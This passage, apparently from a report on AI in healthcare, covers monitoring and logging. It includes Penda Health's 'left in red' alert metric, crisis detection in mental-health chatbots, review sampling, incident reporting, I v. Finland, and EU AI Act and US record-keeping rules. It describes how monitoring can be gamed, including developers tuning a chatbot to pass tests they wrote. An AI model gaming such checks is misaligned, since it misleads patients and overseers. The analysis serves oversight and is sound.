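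A hospital can keep an audit trail for years without ever using it for an audit. Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, define auditing as a structured assessment against criteria such as bias, accuracy and compliance. Their definition does not mention the auditor's independence. Stokes and Houser (2026), in *AI Governance in Health Information Practice*, suggest that health records departments review differences between AI-written summaries and clinicians' final notes. A department can do this review itself, but an outsider should repeat part of it, because staff who chose a tool and defended its cost are badly placed to judge it.

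### From a log entry to safer care

A log entry makes care safer only if the system records the event, someone reads the entry, that person understands it, and someone with the authority to act does so. If each of these four steps works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, 66 percent of events lead to action. Recording every event would raise that only to 73 percent.

Monitoring of the agency's robots could fail at any of the steps. If a robot doesn't record its score, nobody can see that a "dose taken" entry barely passed the threshold. If it does, the agency's nurse may receive sixty doubtful entries every morning and have time to check only ten. She may not know that 0.83 is a weak score when the threshold is 0.80. If she works out that the threshold is too low, only the manufacturer can change it, and she may have no contact there.

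*Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Palama, Kadiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends that institutions decide in advance who receives each monitoring result and who must act on it. The paper offers no data on whether this works, but the recommendation directly addresses the nurse's problem. At least one of these people needs the authority to switch the system off.

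### Penda Health's "left in red" rate

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found a way to measure the last part of this chain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Whenever a clinician moved on from a field such as diagnosis or medications, the software sent the notes so far to the model. A green response meant no concern, and a yellow one offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red response appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge but did not have to act on. If the clinician changed the notes, the model checked them again.

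The study ran from January 30 to April 18, 2025, in 15 clinics and covered nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly assigned the tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in *shadow mode*, meaning it called the model and logged the responses but displayed nothing.

Penda's managers could see more than 8,000 model calls a day, far too many to read, so they tracked one number. This was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. They calculated it directly from the log, so clinicians had no extra work.

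At first the rate was 35 to 40 percent both for clinicians who received warnings and for those who did not. Penda could not tell from the rate alone whether clinicians had missed the warnings, left them unread, or disagreed with them. Its staff reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound. They also sat with clinicians at every clinic and found that responses were arriving late because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when advice was of little use.

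Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda also coached clinicians, recognised those who used the tool well, and sent each clinician their own rate and rank among colleagues. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it.

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The table gives the reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool:

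| Type of error | First month | Main period, from March |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Chance could explain the first month's figures for diagnosis and treatment. The later improvement is consistent with the idea that tracking the rate and acting on it made the tool more effective. But Penda changed the software, the coaching and the incentives around the same time, so nobody can say how much the monitoring contributed.

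The rate could also improve without better care, because a red alert clears when the model's rating changes, and fuller notes alone may be enough to change it. By the end of the study, notes from clinicians with the tool had a median of about 600 characters, compared with 490 from the others. Like the model, the physicians rated the notes, so part of the measured improvement could be better writing. Eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

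A later randomised trial of the tool, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the rest. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The notes were again better with the tool. On this evidence, "left in red" is a good measure of whether clinicians respond to warnings, but it has not been shown to measure whether patients benefit.

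The rate also counts each visit as one of only two outcomes, but clinicians often follow part of an alert's advice. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent.

In the first study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they were not reliably visible in the study's early weeks and the software did not yet have a field for recording acknowledgements. In the shadow group, where the software logged alerts but by design showed them to nobody, a young adult with chest pain died after red alerts.

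### What to count

Most monitoring needs only a few counts, provided somebody knows how each can mislead:

| Count | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Whether ten false entries are ten in 100 or ten in 10,000 | A fall may mean that staff have given up on the system |
| Failures | Crashes, lost connections and late answers | An answer that comes after the patient has left may count as a success |
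| Missed escalations | People whom the system should have passed to a nurse | They leave no entry, so the agency needs another source, such as hospital admissions |
| Overrides | Advice that staff reject | Staff may be right to reject it |
| Ignored alerts | Too many alerts, or alerts that nobody sees | Clicking "OK" is not the same as reading |
| Refusals | Questions that the system declines to answer | A refusal looks safe but may leave someone without help |
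| Silence | A person who has stopped responding | She may be on holiday |
| Differences between groups | Faults that affect some patients more | Small groups produce large gaps by chance |
| Version changes | The date on which a new fault began | The vendor may not announce every change |
| Complaints | Problems for which nobody created a field | Most people never complain |

The number of uses is the easiest of these to forget, because nobody investigates an evening when nothing went wrong. Without it, the agency cannot tell whether false entries rose because the detector got worse or because more robots were in use.

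Overrides need the most thought. The experts in the Kenyan trial judged 91.8 percent of the red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2 percent to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. A clinic that aimed for no overrides would be asking its clinicians to follow bad advice in about four of every hundred red alerts. But the same experts thought 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, so a clinic should not assume its staff are right either. It has to read a sample of overrides and judge whether each was justified.

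Feedback buttons are less useful than their popularity suggests. Penda's clinicians rated 12.5 percent of 155,450 responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 94.5 percent of those ratings were positive. The share of thumbs down fell from about 13 percent in the first two weeks, while Penda was still adjusting the prompts, to 4 to 7 percent afterwards, so the ratings did track an improvement. But they can't be used to judge the seven in eight responses that nobody rated.

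Rebocho and colleagues use the term *fairness drift* for a gap in accuracy that opens between groups of patients over time. The methods used in Bern to detect such gaps, including the cumulative sum, need large groups. Which groups to compare depends on the system. For the robots, the agency should compare women with men, and clients who keep the camera on with those who keep it off.

Settings can also change by accident. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error switched AI Consult on for some clinicians who were meant to work without it. The team noticed and corrected the error, but anyone comparing the two groups without a record of it would have misread the results. Stokes and Houser advise hospitals to track vendors' updates and keep records of versions. Marking each change on the same graph as the failures is an easy way to use those records.

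### Chatbots, companions and automated nurse calls

Mental-health chatbots, companions for older people and automated nurse calls provide care through conversation, so the record of what the system did also contains what the person confided.

Explicit statements, such as "I want to end my life", are the easiest sign of distress for software to detect. If an 82-year-old says she doesn't want to be a bother to anyone any more, her meaning is less clear, because she may only be talking about her daughter's long drive. A speaker's tone of voice may help software detect distress in such cases. At a meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers on November 6, 2025, the company Kintsugi presented software that screens for depression and anxiety from the sound of speech.

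Researchers at Dartmouth tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot in a randomised trial, and Nicholas Jacobson of that team described its safeguards at the same meeting. A classifier looked for signs of crisis and offered ways to get help, and staff read every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. Reading every message makes the classifier's misses less dangerous. This is possible in a trial, but a company with a million users can't do it. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) gives no error rate for Therabot's classifier or for Kintsugi's software.

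The advisers wanted developers to measure, before a device goes on sale, how often it misses a safety event. They also judged that AI systems could not yet reliably detect suicidality without a clinician. Models have improved since then, but a buyer still needs the miss rate for the version being sold, measured on people like those who will use it. A rate measured on students typing to a chatbot would be a poor guide to the rate for older people talking to a robot.

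Signs of dependence, such as hours of use, conversations at three in the morning, and days without a break, are easier for software to record but harder to interpret. If the woman talks to her robot for two hours a day, she may be withdrawing from people, or she may have company that she would otherwise lack. A change in her routine, such as no longer going to her lunch club, is more informative. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the meeting about patients who had wanted more contact with people but whose attachment to an AI tool got in the way. Companies treat time spent with a product as a sign of success, so someone outside the sales department should review the usage figures.

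Automated nurse calls have a different weak point, the handover to a nurse. Suppose a system phones heart patients each morning to ask about their weight and breathing. If a patient reports that she can't lie flat, the system requests a nurse. The log should record the request and the nurse's answer as separate events. Otherwise, a call that rang unanswered for ten minutes will count as an escalation.

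An unanswered call is only a weak sign that something is wrong, because so many people don't pick up these calls. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, about 61 percent did not respond. A service that sent someone to check after every unanswered call would soon run out of staff. It could instead look for changes in each patient's usual pattern, and visit the same afternoon if someone who has answered forty days in a row misses a call.

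### What the FDA's advisers and state laws ask for

The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. The advisers wanted monitoring after launch to cover engagement, possible overuse, changes in performance, and any spread to unapproved uses. They also wanted clear ways for clinicians and patients to report harm. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they discussed a plan to give the prescriber access to information about the patient's use. Monitoring data could include adherence, symptoms, and engagement.

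None of this is binding. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none for mental health, and most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products that it does not review.

State laws on companion chatbots reach some of those products. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out what three of them require:

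| Law | In force | What the operator must detect | What it must publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Suicidal thoughts, using evidence-based methods | Number of crisis referrals, yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or intent, using evidence-based methods | Number of crisis referrals, in a yearly public report |
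| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders, using reasonable methods | Number of crisis referrals, on its website and in its app |

All three also require operators to publish their safety protocols. Oregon's protocol must cover what happens when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. For other states, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists a Nebraska law that takes effect in July 2027 and a Tennessee ban, in force since July 2026, on AI systems that present themselves as licensed mental-health professionals.

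The referral count is weak evidence of safety. An operator that reports 500 referrals may have detected 500 of 550 people in crisis, or 500 of 5,000. An operator that displays the hotline whenever someone types "tired" will report a high number and may look diligent. Operators would make their reports far more useful, without revealing anything about an individual, if they added the number of users and the share of scripted crisis conversations that the chatbot detects.

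Coverage also depends on the setting. Oregon's law exempts software that solely supports the care of patients or residents in a facility, so it might cover a companion robot in the woman's flat but not in a care home.

Under a proposed California bill, a chatbot would have to stop when a user credibly expressed a crisis, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. It could resume only after a human moderator had reviewed the expression, decided what to do and documented the decision. This would produce a record of what someone did, which a referral count does not provide. But the person in crisis would get no reply from the chatbot in the meantime, so the requirement's value would depend on how quickly the moderator stepped in.

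### How many conversations to read

If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that a randomly chosen conversation is free of it is 0.999. The chance that *n* conversations are all free of it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, a reviewer needs

1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives *n* = 2,995, or about 3,000. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the failure rate, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000. At five minutes each, 3,000 conversations take 250 hours. If reviewers recognise only 80 percent of the failures they read, the number rises to about 3,750.

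After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, but not necessarily zero. Penda audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of AI Consult before it built the one in the study. Reviewers could rate 99 of them and found no harmful advice, a result compatible with harmful advice in up to 3 percent of cases. In the later trial, experts rated 1.1 percent of red alerts as clearly unsafe and inappropriate. The two figures come from different versions and different kinds of response, but if the earlier version had had the same rate, reviewers rating 99 cases would have found no harmful advice about one time in three.

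*Random sampling* is the only one of the usual methods that gives a fair estimate of how often something goes wrong. It is wasteful for rare failures, as the 250 hours show. The reviewer also has to decide whether to sample conversations or people. Someone who talks to a chatbot fifty times a week will be overrepresented in a sample of conversations, so an operator that wants to know how many people it has failed should sample people.

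*Risk-triggered review* concentrates on cases that something has flagged. Penda's figures allow a test of how well this works, because physicians rated visits without seeing the model's final colour:

| Share of visits with an error in | Final response red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

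Treatment errors were twice as common in red visits as in green ones, but a third of green visits also had a treatment error. A reviewer who read only the red visits would miss those errors. The colour did not help find errors in tests.

*Review by another model* makes it possible to read everything. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same rating form as the physicians. On whether a patient's history contained an error, agreement between two physicians was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the physicians was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3. The models agreed with the physicians at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other, but the physicians' own agreement was low.

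The models' ratings also showed a larger reduction in treatment errors with the tool, at 21.5 and 19.1 percent, compared with 12.7 percent in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians had spent weeks writing notes that satisfied one OpenAI model, and two others then rated those notes. Model reviewers can also be too strict. In the replayed hospital cases that Chen and colleagues studied, a model rated about twice as many decisions unsafe as clinicians did. Before relying on a model reviewer, an organisation should have people rate a few hundred of the same cases without seeing the model's ratings, and repeat this whenever the reviewer or the model it reviews changes.

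Combining the methods still leaves some cases undetected. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, 100 of which contain signs of serious distress. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces 1,089 flags, of which 90 are real. Staff could read all the flagged conversations in about 180 hours, at ten minutes each. The ten missed conversations are among the other 98,911, and reviewers would have to read more than 25,000 of these, randomly chosen, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

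Scripted tests are a better way to measure how often a chatbot misses a crisis. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT urged the FDA to require interfaces through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test mental-health chatbots with simulated crises. If a chatbot misses 30 of 300 scripted crises, its miss rate on such scripts is probably between 7 and 14 percent. The test takes hours instead of months and uses no private conversations. It covers only the kinds of distress that the scriptwriters thought of, so the scripts should include people who play down their distress because they don't want to be a bother.

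Jacobson preferred to have developers do the continual testing and the FDA audit how they do it, because models change so fast. Developers can test a new version before anyone else, but outsiders still need to write some of the test scripts, since developers can tune a chatbot to pass tests they wrote themselves.

### Incident reports

Incident reports come from people who noticed something wrong, and they pick up faults that nobody thought to count. Any member of Penda's staff can file one, for a near miss as well as for harm. During the ten-week study, staff filed 12 reports, five about patients of clinicians without AI Consult and seven about patients of clinicians with it.

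In three of those seven cases, the tool had given a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. In another three, it had failed to suggest anything safer. One of those three patients received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. Counting ignored alerts would have missed that case, because the clinician had no relevant alert to ignore. In the seventh case, the notes lacked the necessary detail.

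Reports are useless for measuring how often things go wrong. The study's published figures imply that physicians saw a treatment error in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. Many of those errors presumably did no harm that anyone noticed, but 12 reports from nearly 40,000 visits, about three in 10,000, still can't be treated as a representative sample of errors. A rise in reports may even be good news if staff have become more willing to file them.

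In the United States, companies that make or import medical devices, and facilities that use them, must report certain adverse events and faults to the FDA. Clinicians, patients and family carers may also report them, and the agency invites reports of mistakes in using a device and of treatments that failed. If the robot counted as a medical device, the daughter could report the false entry.

A problem report is much more useful if it includes the event's identifier. A "report a problem" button beside each entry could attach it automatically.

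Someone then has to check properly whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. AECL failed to do this when staff in Yakima suspected the Therac-25. The robot's manufacturer should search every agency's records for entries with the same version and similar scores, and tell the agency how many it found.

### Monitoring as surveillance

All these methods involve watching people, and some of those people will object. Penda's clinicians learned how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. Penda regarded this as encouragement, and many clinicians were surprised by their own results. But those with the highest "left in red" rates, who were presumably the main target of the rankings, got worse again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

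Ranking also gives a clinician who rightly rejects bad advice a reason to follow it anyway. It is safer to give managers clinic-wide figures and share individual rates only with the clinician and a coach. If a manager has concerns about one person, the fair evidence is what happened in specific cases, including whether the alerts were right. Monitoring can work without rankings. The Kenyan trial added no incentives, and clinicians still followed at least part of the advice in 77 percent of the red alerts that the experts reviewed.

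The objection to monitoring is more serious for patients. A patient may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because she believes no person will read the conversation. If she learns that staff review conversations, she may stop writing or choose her words to avoid the classifier, and the operator then loses both the warning signs and her trust. However, Therabot's staff could step in only because they were reading the conversations.

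The operator should tell users at the start, in a sentence or two, what will lead a person to read their conversations. Names can be removed from text before random review, although removal is never perfect. Penda trains its clinicians to keep identifying details out of their notes, but its data team still found possible ones in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. Conversations with an AI companion, in which users often mention grandchildren and street names, would contain far more.

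Monitoring for silence also reduces the woman's privacy, because the system must learn when she usually gets up, talks and goes to bed. Her robot could compare each day with that routine itself and send the agency only the message "unusually quiet since 09:00". The agency could then phone her without keeping a timetable of her days.

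## The duty to keep records and how long to keep them

Monitoring mostly uses records from the last few weeks, but someone who suspects a past wrong may need much older ones. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a European Court of Human Rights case, a nurse wanted to know who had read her medical file at a public hospital, but the hospital had no way to find out.

### I v. Finland

The nurse worked in the hospital's eye clinic and, because she had HIV, was also a patient of its infectious diseases clinic. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew. At that time, any member of staff could read the patient register. In November 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had opened her file. The hospital's system recorded only the five most recent times a file was opened, showed the department but not the person, and deleted these records when the file went back to the archive.

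She sued and lost. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but it found no firm evidence that anyone had read her file unlawfully. It ordered her to pay the health authority's legal costs. The European Court of Human Rights then decided unanimously in her favour, reasoning as follows:

1. Information about a patient's health is part of her private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The state answers for what a public hospital does.
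2. Article 8 obliges the state to protect private life actively, as well as to refrain from interfering with it. The hospital could therefore be at fault for failing to secure the file, even if nobody had deliberately disclosed it.
3. A Finnish act of 1987 already required hospitals to secure personal data against unlawful access.
4. This hospital had not complied. Staff who were not treating the nurse could read her file, and nobody could later establish who had done so.
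5. The Finnish courts had expected her to prove that poor security caused the leak, which overlooked the hospital's own poor record-keeping. She would have been better placed if the hospital had restricted access to the staff treating her, or had logged everyone who opened the file.
6. A right to claim compensation after a leak was not enough. She was entitled to practical and effective protection against unauthorised access in the first place.

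The court awarded her about €34,000, including €8,000 for distress and €20,000 for legal costs.

The court treated a log as one of two controls that would have helped, and it called the breach of the Finnish act decisive. The judgment therefore does not establish that a missing log is a human rights violation in itself, though it is sometimes read that way. The case also concerned who had read a file, so it gives little guidance on whether a hospital must record what an AI model displayed. But the court's reasoning about proof does apply to AI. It is unfair to hold a gap in the evidence against the patient if only the hospital or the manufacturer could have kept that evidence.

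The hospital's log overwrote entries too soon, as a care robot with a small buffer would. The nurse made her request more than four and a half years after she first became suspicious. Even a complete log would have been useless to her if the hospital had deleted each entry after six months, the minimum retention period under the EU AI Act.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, a legal category that depends mainly on a system's purpose. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended this summer.

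Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A company that fails to keep its logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small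 firms.

The Act leaves most practical questions open. It lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a sepsis alarm or a care robot. The logging articles also do not specify whether a log must include the model's version, inputs or scores, how accurate its clock must be, or how to protect it from tampering. If a robot logged only "dose taken, 20:03", the agency would have little to monitor, but the manufacturer could argue that the log complied.

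These articles leave two other gaps that matter after an accident. They do not require a company to stop deleting logs when somebody reports harm, and they require it to keep only the logs under its control. If a robot sends its pictures to a model on a third company's servers, that company may hold the only record of the model's answer, and neither the manufacturer nor the agency controls that record. The Act does require the manufacturer and such a supplier to agree in writing on information and technical access, so the manufacturer can use that agreement to ask for the logs.

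Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, much longer than they must keep logs. Five years after launch, an inspector could therefore read how the manufacturer tested the tablet detector but might find no record of what it did in its first four years.

### Which care systems fall under it, and when

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the official reasons for the changes, cites late technical standards and the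 slow creation of national authorities.

Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone systems. A medical product falls in the other group if its AI is the product or a safety component of it, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment before sale. Under EU device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment, but the simplest devices do not.

| System | Likely position | Logging duties from |
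|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency calls or emergency patients | Annex III | December 2027 |
| A public authority's tool for deciding who qualifies for care | Annex III | December 2027 |
| Pricing of health insurance | Annex III | December 2027 |
| A companion robot that infers emotions from faces or voices | Annex III | December 2027 |
| A deterioration alarm or scan reader that needs independent assessment | Medical device | August 2028 |
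| A care robot that counts as machinery and not as a medical device | Machinery rules | New machinery requirements due by August 2028 |
| An ambient scribe that only drafts notes | Usually neither | None under these articles |
| A model that predicts missed appointments | Usually neither | None under these articles |

The table shows likely positions because a system's classification depends on its *intended purpose*, which the provider defines. If the vendor of an AI scribe adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, the software may count as a medical device. A triage tool may be both a medical device and an Annex III system, and its provider would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

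The woman's robot is hard to classify under the amended Act. The definition of a safety component includes any system whose failure would endanger health, and this seems the better fit because a false "dose taken" can lead a doctor to raise a dose. The definition also excludes AI used solely for user assistance or convenience, and a manufacturer could describe tablet reminders that way. But sales material counts as evidence of intended purpose. A manufacturer that promises in a brochure that the robot "makes sure Mum takes her tablets" would undermine its claim that the robot only offers convenience.

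If the robot is machinery, the omnibus changes who has to keep its logs. It removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk duties and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. The recital on this change lists the Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, and the provider's duty in Article 19, but not Article 26. On that basis, the manufacturer would have to keep logs but the care agency would not, although the family is most likely to ask the agency for them.

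A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, a model counts as on the market once its first unit is sold. A manufacturer that sold one robot in July 2028 could therefore go on selling identical robots for years without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

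### Two ways the device rules could still change

In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to the rules on medical devices that would also move devices to the part of the Act that now covers machinery. The high-risk duties, including logging, would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains.

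The omnibus negotiators rejected that move. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that on May 7, 2026 the Council and the Parliament agreed to leave medical devices fully within the Act, and concludes that the Commission's plan will not go ahead. That conclusion may be premature, because the device reform is a separate bill that is still moving through both institutions. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* calls the bill critical to resolving the industry association's remaining concerns about the omnibus. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's original text. According to a progress report from the Council of the EU, the full Parliament is expected to vote on its position early in 2027.

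The reform could also take devices out of the high-risk group indirectly. An AI device is high-risk only if it needs an independent assessment, so exempting more devices from assessment would also exempt them from the logging duties. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks, though its members have a financial interest because they sell those checks.

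The omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law already protects people equally well. The Commission may then limit certain duties for those products, including those in Articles 12 and 19 but not those in Article 26. A hospital would therefore still have to keep an AI device's logs, but the manufacturer's duty to build good logging into the device could become weaker.

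### The United States

US law has no equivalent of Article 12 for clinical AI. The nearest general duty is the *audit controls* standard in HIPAA's Security Rule, which requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The standard applies to any of their AI systems that hold such data, regardless of how risky the AI's advice is. It doesn't specify what to record, and hospitals have generally met it with access logs. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a robot that a family buys for itself.

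Lawyers and hospitals disagree about how long HIPAA requires these logs to be kept. The Security Rule requires organisations to keep their written policies for six years, along with records of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the rule requires them to document. On a broad reading, this includes audit logs because they are required records of activity. On a narrow reading, it includes only documents about the logs, such as the hospital's logging policy and the reports of its reviews, and the hospital decides how long to keep the log entries.

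The narrow reading fits the text better. The rule uses the word "document" where it requires documentation, for example of security incidents and their outcomes, and the audit controls standard does not use that word. Even so, the log entries that show how an incident happened may be part of that documentation. Many hospitals keep everything for six years to be safe. This is sensible for compact access logs, but caution is a poor reason to keep prompts and video that long.

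In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule, with more detailed requirements for audit trails and system logs. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal. If adopted as proposed, it would mainly improve records of who did what in a computer system, not of what an AI model displayed.

Federal rules for health software address AI more directly. A 2024 rule, HTI-1, requires developers of certified electronic health records to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. The 31 required items include the tool's intended use, the data behind it, how well it performed in tests and how often the developer updates it. This information is similar to a model card and describes how the tool was designed. For simpler tools based on written clinical guidelines, the rule also requires software to export feedback with the action taken,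 the user, the date and the place. That feedback is much closer to an event record, but the requirement does not cover the predictive models whose errors are hardest to explain.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. Developers had complained about the burden, and a long list of attributes is of little use if no clinician opens it. But investigators need stated accuracy figures to compare with a tool's results in practice, as with the Epic sepsis model. Without a federal requirement, a hospital would have to get them through its contract.

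The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 together with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. It has seven elements:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
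- staff training

Hospitals cannot do the monitoring or reporting without records, so the guidance implies logging. But retention is not one of its seven elements, and the guidance is voluntary. It could become more influential if accreditors start asking for evidence of monitoring. The FDA's consultations on performance after launch also leave retention to manufacturers and hospitals for now.

### The missing standard

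Neither the AI Act nor US law specifies what a log entry should contain, so much depends on ISO/IEC 24970, the standard for AI system logging. Smith reported that it was still a final draft in June 2026. At that stage ISO's members vote on the text and normally make only editorial changes, so a manufacturer can already design for it with little risk.

The EU must adopt an international standard as a *harmonised standard* and list it in its Official Journal before authorities will presume that a product built to it meets the corresponding requirement of the AI Act. Until then, each manufacturer has to argue that its own log satisfies Article 12. How long a care agency should keep log entries depends on what they reveal and who may need them, so a shared format would not settle that question.

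### The duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely kept, lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (*data minimisation*) and keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires (*storage limitation*). It gives health data extra protection. HIPAA has a similar but weaker rule, called "minimum necessary", which restricts the use and disclosure of patient data more than how long it is stored.

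These duties are compatible with a duty to keep logs, provided the organisation decides what each kind of record is for. Keeping records in case somebody complains is a difficult purpose to limit, because almost any record might one day be evidence, and an agency that always accepted this reason would delete almost nothing. A better test is to ask which question a record could help answer, how likely someone is to ask it after a given time, and whether a less revealing record would be enough. By this test, an agency can justify keeping lid times and scores for much longer than video.

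Deleting records can also protect the organisation that deletes them. A manufacturer that erases scores after six months protects privacy, but it also erases evidence of its own faults. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and usually gives injured people three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage and its source. If a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the manufacturer still has, so the presumption may not apply if it deleted the log long before anyone complained. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep logs only briefly.

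A retention schedule that the agency and the manufacturer agree on before anything goes wrong is the best protection against both storing too much and deleting records to hide something. The software should apply the schedule automatically and log each deletion, so that a later reader can tell a routine deletion from a cover-up. Under the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can also ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs, but she has to know about the data before they are deleted.

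### A schedule for the robot

Once somebody reports a problem, the agency can put a *hold* on the relevant records, which suspends deletion until the investigation or claim ends. The ordinary retention period therefore only has to cover the time that people usually take to notice a harm. It does not have to cover the years of argument that may follow. On this basis, a reasonable schedule for the woman's robot would be:

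| Record | Ordinary period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera clips around each dose, if she has consented | 72 hours | A nurse can check the tablet box in that time |
| Raw movements and position | 7 days | They help to explain a fall but reveal her routine |
| Memory snapshots and reasoning text | 30 days | They give leads on recent faults but may contain guesses about her |
| Event records: lid times, scores, threshold, version, output, corrections | 3 years, with her name replaced by a code after 6 months | Some harms take years to appear |
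| Log of who opened her records | 6 years | She may learn of a leak long afterwards |
| Changes to the software, approvals and test results | 10 years after the last sale of that model | There are few entries, and they contain almost nothing about clients |
| Monthly counts of uses, corrections and confirmed false entries | 10 years | They contain no names |
| Anything connected with a reported problem | Until the case closes, with a review every year | The agency knows that someone needs it |

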